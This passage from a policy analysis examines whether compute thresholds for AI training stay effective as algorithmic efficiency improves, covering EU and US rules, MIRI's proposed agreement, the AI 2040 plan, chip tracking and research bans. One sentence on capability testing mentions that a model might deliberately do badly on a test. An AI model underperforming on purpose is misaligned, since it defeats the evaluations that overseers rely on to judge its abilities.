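| Existing public work and their own inventions only | 1.5 to 2 | 6.6 to 11.4 |

Secrecy might add one to seven years to a wait of about four. A leak or automated research outside the project could shorten these times. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. If a frontier model is similar in size, one theft could give outside developers all of its capabilities without further delay.

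The slowdown would also take time to appear. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made their training almost seven times as efficient using ideas others had already published. Outsiders could probably keep making progress from existing papers in the same way for a year or two, and a government watching their progress then might wrongly conclude that secrecy had made no difference.

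## Keeping a limit effective as efficiency rises

Most of the waiting times above assume premise 4, that the limit stays fixed while methods improve. A government can instead lower the limit every year, restrict chips or research as well, or replace the count of operations with some other test. But so far, European governments have mostly pressed for a higher EU threshold.

### Pressure in both directions

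The compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute used for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals, for the number of models ever released above each threshold.

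| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the interval, though the trends they used came partly from those same years. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26. That is far below the forecast for the end of the year, but the count probably misses many newer models.

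Each additional model a rule covers takes up the regulator's staff time, and as training gets cheaper, more of the developers covered are small. Kumar and Manning suggest either hiring more regulators and easing the duties on less risky models, or narrowing the rule. One narrower rule would cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under the median forecast, it would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028.

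Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability as an upper limit on how fast a regulator might have to lower it, because society may meanwhile get better at coping with that capability. They also see a dilemma, because better methods let start-ups and academics train models as concerning as those the original threshold was set to cover. A regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to cover these models burdens more and more small developers.

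For a reporting rule, the case for raising the threshold is often the stronger one. Such a rule gives the government an early look at models whose abilities nobody yet knows, and a capability that many companies have had for three years without serious harm needs less scrutiny. But if the government's goal is to keep others from getting the capability, its spread to many companies means that the policy has failed.

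Tying the threshold to the largest run might suit a government that only wants to stay ahead, but it works against one that wants to reserve a capability. Suppose a government forbids outside developers to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and that run grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the best run outsiders may legally do becomes 13.5 times as effective annually. They reach the frontier's starting level in under 11 months, compared with 2.1 years under a fixed limit, and then stay about 11 months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to reserve a capability would therefore lose exclusive access to it more than a year sooner than under a fixed limit.

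### What regulators may change today

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its compute threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 operations, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

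The Act also defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the threshold should move with the frontier. On that reading, the Commission should raise it even though the same 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year.

France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in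 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April it still hadn't committed to a change, and the threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

In the United States, the revoked executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly. Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds checked at least every couple of months. California's process is slower. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that contain the threshold, but the legislature has to make any change.

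Lawmakers wrote these procedures for reporting and safety rules, where a late update means some wasted filings or a few missed models. Under an excluding limit, delay does more harm. The European discussion had begun by July 2025 and had produced no change a year later. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by two-thirds in that time.

### Lowering the limit every year

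The obvious remedy is a schedule that lowers the limit as fast as methods improve. The most detailed proposal to test this against is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre.

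These limits are consistent today, because 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if the ban's threshold has to fall threefold a year to keep excluding the same capability, after about 17 months it drops to what those 16 chips can do in one year. From then on, the permitted cluster has to shrink threefold a year too. It reaches a single H100 about four years after the agreement begins, or in less than two years if efficiency rises tenfold a year.

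Scher and colleagues similarly expect that under such a trend, any verification regime short of a draconian one could last only a few years, because consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Long before that, the schedule would extend the limit to many more developers. Kumar and Manning's data for the end of 2023 contain 4 models above 10^25 operations, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The true numbers at the lower levels are higher, since the database covers only notable models. A limit of 10^23 would also bind a university department that could run one eight-chip server for a year. Few of these developers would be interested in dangerous capabilities, but the government would still have to inspect them.

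The government also has to guess the efficiency factor. If it assumes 3 and the true factor is 10, an outsider who starts with a hundredth of the compute needed still catches up, after 3.8 years instead of the two it would take under a fixed limit. If the government instead assumes 10 when the true factor is 3, it shuts down a great deal of harmless work.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, almost two years of progress at a factor of 3 per year. Inspectors can see a limit becoming less effective when the compute needed falls steadily, but they might get no warning of a jump like that. Lowering the limit afterwards doesn't affect models that outsiders have already trained.

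A safety margin helps with jumps in efficiency. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. On problems with checkable answers, the gains from reasoning training would have used up that whole margin. Running models for longer adds uncertainty, though MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* concludes from the available data that it does not make a training threshold completely ineffective.

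### Keeping track of chips

A limit on operations does little unless its enforcers know who has the chips. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because a small number of factories make nearly all of them. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no trace in sales or financial records, that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that militaries may refuse to show inspectors what they hold. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips.

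Scher and colleagues would monitor chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, measurements of electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They would include old chips, although monitoring only new ones would be cheaper. Old chips will soon be a small share of the world's total, but there could still be enough of them for a dangerous training run.

The same point applies to optimistic estimates of how many chips governments could find. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports an estimate that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 15,000 of every million chips unaccounted for, and Barnett's estimate of the number needed to train a frontier model starts at 10,000. The forecasters who made the 98.5% estimate calculate that a secret project using the missing chips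 would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They are concerned with a race to superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. A group that only wanted to match an older model would need far less time, and efficiency gains would keep reducing the number of chips it needed.

If developers spread training over many sites, inspectors must also watch smaller clusters, which makes the limit more expensive and more intrusive to enforce.

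Some preparation is fairly cheap. Barnett recommends that governments require new chips to work only if they securely report their location. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing over the internet instead. That would keep the hardware in large data centres, where inspectors could find it later, while still letting smaller developers use it. But those developers would depend on a few cloud companies, and a government that controlled those companies could cut off outside developers without passing a limit on operations.

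The value of such preparation depends on when the government acts. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress is one of five he rates as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

### Restricting research into efficiency

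A government could try to keep a compute limit effective by stopping people from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues include this in their agreement, though they write that they "are not excited about the prospect". They argue that capability comes from both compute and methods, so a state that limits only one lets progress continue through the other. Barnett's earlier study supports this. It found that about half of past pre-training improvements would have been possible under a very tight compute cap.

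The paper distinguishes the steady yearly decline in the compute needed for a given capability from sudden jumps in efficiency like the Transformer. It adds a third danger, a kind of AI that doesn't use deep learning and needs far less compute. No schedule for lowering the limit could account for this third danger in advance.

Under the agreement, states would outlaw research that advances general AI capabilities or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

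Barnett agrees that the small number of experts helps, because a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. He also describes several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. And if AI systems can do the research, interviewing humans won't reveal much.

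Restrictions on sharing methods would do great harm to open science even if they could be enforced. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040, a plan described below, one reader proposed security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, citing wartime secrecy about radar as a precedent. One of the plan's co-authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' safety arguments. Another commenter asked what would happen once someone found an extremely efficient method. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the first reader wanted, both governments would know the method and either could secretly use it.

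A ban on research is hard to combine with a national project, because the project has to keep looking for better methods. MIRI's version applies to everyone, so a new technique is a sign of cheating wherever it appears. If one government exempted its own scientists, it would have to tell permitted discoveries from forbidden ones and keep the permitted ones from leaking. It also could not stop foreign researchers from looking for better methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A project that kept working would stay ahead for longer, but on this estimate a purely American research ban would do little to keep any current capability scarce.

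### Whether a hard cap makes a research ban unnecessary

Forethought argues that Scher and colleagues overstate the need for a research ban. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, but much of that fall seems to have depended on training runs getting larger. If so, a hard cap on training would stay effective for longer than a threefold yearly fall implies, and governments would have less reason to police research.

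Whitfill and colleagues offer some support with a different argument. In their model, spending on compute drives the discovery of better methods, so when growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress slows with it. They derive that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Their experimental evidence is limited, and the model's design rules out runaway progress from software alone.

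How much this helps depends on how high the cap is and whom it covers. The effect is large for very small runs, but at MIRI's cap of 10^24 the threefold rate remains a reasonable starting point. A national project whose own runs kept growing would weaken the effect further. Its researchers would find methods that work at large scale, and any that leaked and also worked at 10^24 would help developers outside the project.

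Forethought also warns that its argument could support the opposite conclusion. If each new level of compute makes a different set of methods possible, past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones, and progress at a fixed level of compute might be faster than expected.

### Letting compute grow and slowing the methods

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would do roughly the reverse of what MIRI proposes. The nonprofit, known for its earlier scenario AI 2027, presents the new one as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's main aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

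The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips into data centres that either country could audit. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using them to learn how to make more capable AI safe. Research would be public, but regulators would try to make most improvement come from larger training runs and little from better methods.

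Forethought reports that the largest runs in the plan grow from 10^26 operations now to 10^32 in 2035. This millionfold increase over nine years works out to about 4.6-fold a year, which is close to the recent trend. All of the slowing therefore has to come from something other than slower growth in compute.

The plan relies mainly on limiting compute because a developer can't hide a training run of 10^30 operations from inspectors, whereas anyone can copy a method. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement between distrustful governments can work, because either side could hide a few scattered machines. He thinks completely stopping improvements in methods and chips might require authoritarian measures. The plan therefore includes less drastic steps to slow them and is meant to be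 completed before the limit becomes unenforceable.

Forethought objects that growing compute makes the methods harder to suppress. It gives the example of a world that had never discovered the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat the older design by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and a researcher running large experiments could hardly miss it. In a small experiment, the same idea might show little or no gain. The added compute would also make possible methods that nobody can test today.

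This seems right for methods that improve with scale. Such methods are less clearly a problem for access by small developers, since a method that helps only above 10^28 operations does nothing for someone limited to 10^24. The danger to a limit comes from methods that work at both scales, and from the much greater number of experiments that large data centres allow. *AI 2040* also proposes publishing what researchers find, which would remove the delay that secrecy would cause for outside developers.

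The reader who wanted criminal penalties thinks the research community will probably discover a far more efficient way to train AI and publish it. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that inventions that work with much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. Another reader, who helped to produce *AI 2040*, prefers a version that cuts the supply of chips and lets methods improve, and guesses that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. At an efficiency factor of 3, 15 years would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 14-millionfold, so this reader must be assuming that scarce chips slow research a great deal.

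*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor everyone's use of compute but has no real procedures for deciding what to allow. Without such procedures, an adjustable limit that two governments must agree to change could stay too high for as long as they disagree. The plan's authors see only a 5% to 20% chance of something like the plan happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

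### Tests other than training compute

Since the link between operations and capability keeps weakening, a regulator might stop counting operations and measure capability directly. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is closer to what governments care about, but they list several practical problems. Testers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result. A developer, or a model, might deliberately do badly on the test. And nobody can run the test until at least part of the model exists.

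The last problem is the most serious for exclusion, because a test can show that an outsider's model has the reserved capability only after the outsider has the model. Barnett adds that developers make many copies during ordinary training, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that all copies of a model are gone. A capability test can justify seizing a model or forbidding its release, but it comes too late to replace a limit on training.

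Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a training run by how much more efficient its methods are than those of a reference date. If methods had become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 operations would count as 3 × 10^26. A limit in effective compute would in theory need no schedule of reductions, because each improvement would automatically lower the permitted number of operations. But the regulator would have to choose a test for measuring the improvement and know how efficient the developer's methods were, which companies keep secret. Estimates of the efficiency factor differ widely, so developers could dispute the regulator's figure. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

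They would keep training compute as a first filter and use tests of the finished model to decide what the developer must do. A government that uses a limit to exclude developers could borrow part of this approach by requiring permission above a fairly low threshold and granting it readily for narrow or clearly harmless projects. Runs in MIRI's middle band similarly need approval. Requiring permission would spare many universities from an outright ban, but the regulator would have to be large enough to handle their applications.

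Separate thresholds for particular fields could also narrow the rule. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works. Specialised biological tools take roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many laboratories could reach any useful threshold, and data quality matters more for these tools than the amount of compute.

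Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that governments should regulate the largest developers as companies instead of singling out models by training compute. In their view, a model's training compute has become a poor guide to its risk, especially since reasoning models arrived, and many risks come from how a company operates, including its security and its internal use of models. They suggest a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger for regulation. California moves partway toward regulating companies by using a revenue test for its stricter duties.

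This is a good argument about whom to supervise, but it doesn't help much with excluding developers. A threshold on research spending covers experiments, which a limit on single training runs misses. But when chips are also getting cheaper, a fixed sum of money weakens as a limit faster than a fixed number of operations does. The small developers that a government trying to exclude developers fears most would also be the last to cross a spending threshold.

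A government could instead license named developers and forbid everyone else from frontier training. Efficiency gains would not make the list of developers out of date, but they would make the ban harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find unlicensed developers who needed fewer chips each year.

### Using the time before the limit expires

A government could also accept that the limit will stop working and use the delay to prepare. Heim and Koessler's reason for sometimes raising a threshold applies here. Outsiders' access to a model matters less if society has learned to withstand what the model can do, so the limit has to work only until those defences are ready.

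Scher and colleagues doubt that the defences would ever be enough. They expect some technologies to favour the attacker permanently, and think attackers could get ahead for a time even where defence eventually wins. Their agreement would therefore last until researchers had a years-long record of success in making AI safe, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. That is much longer than a fixed limit on operations could stay effective at any rate of efficiency growth in the central range, so the agreement depends on its research restrictions.

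A government with a less ambitious aim could use the limit to gain time for defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or replacing vulnerable software. If it holds outsiders to a hundredth of the compute that a capability first took, it has 2 to 4.2 years before they can reach that capability, assuming efficiency rises at a rate in the central range. It could start with the defences that take longest and plan on having two years, since finishing early does little harm compared with finishing after the capability has spread.

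It would be hard to know when the limit had stopped working. Barnett points out that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody can measure in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do. A regulator could get some evidence by regularly training models just below the limit, using the best public methods, and testing them for the reserved capability. If one of these models passed, outsiders could probably train one too, or already had.
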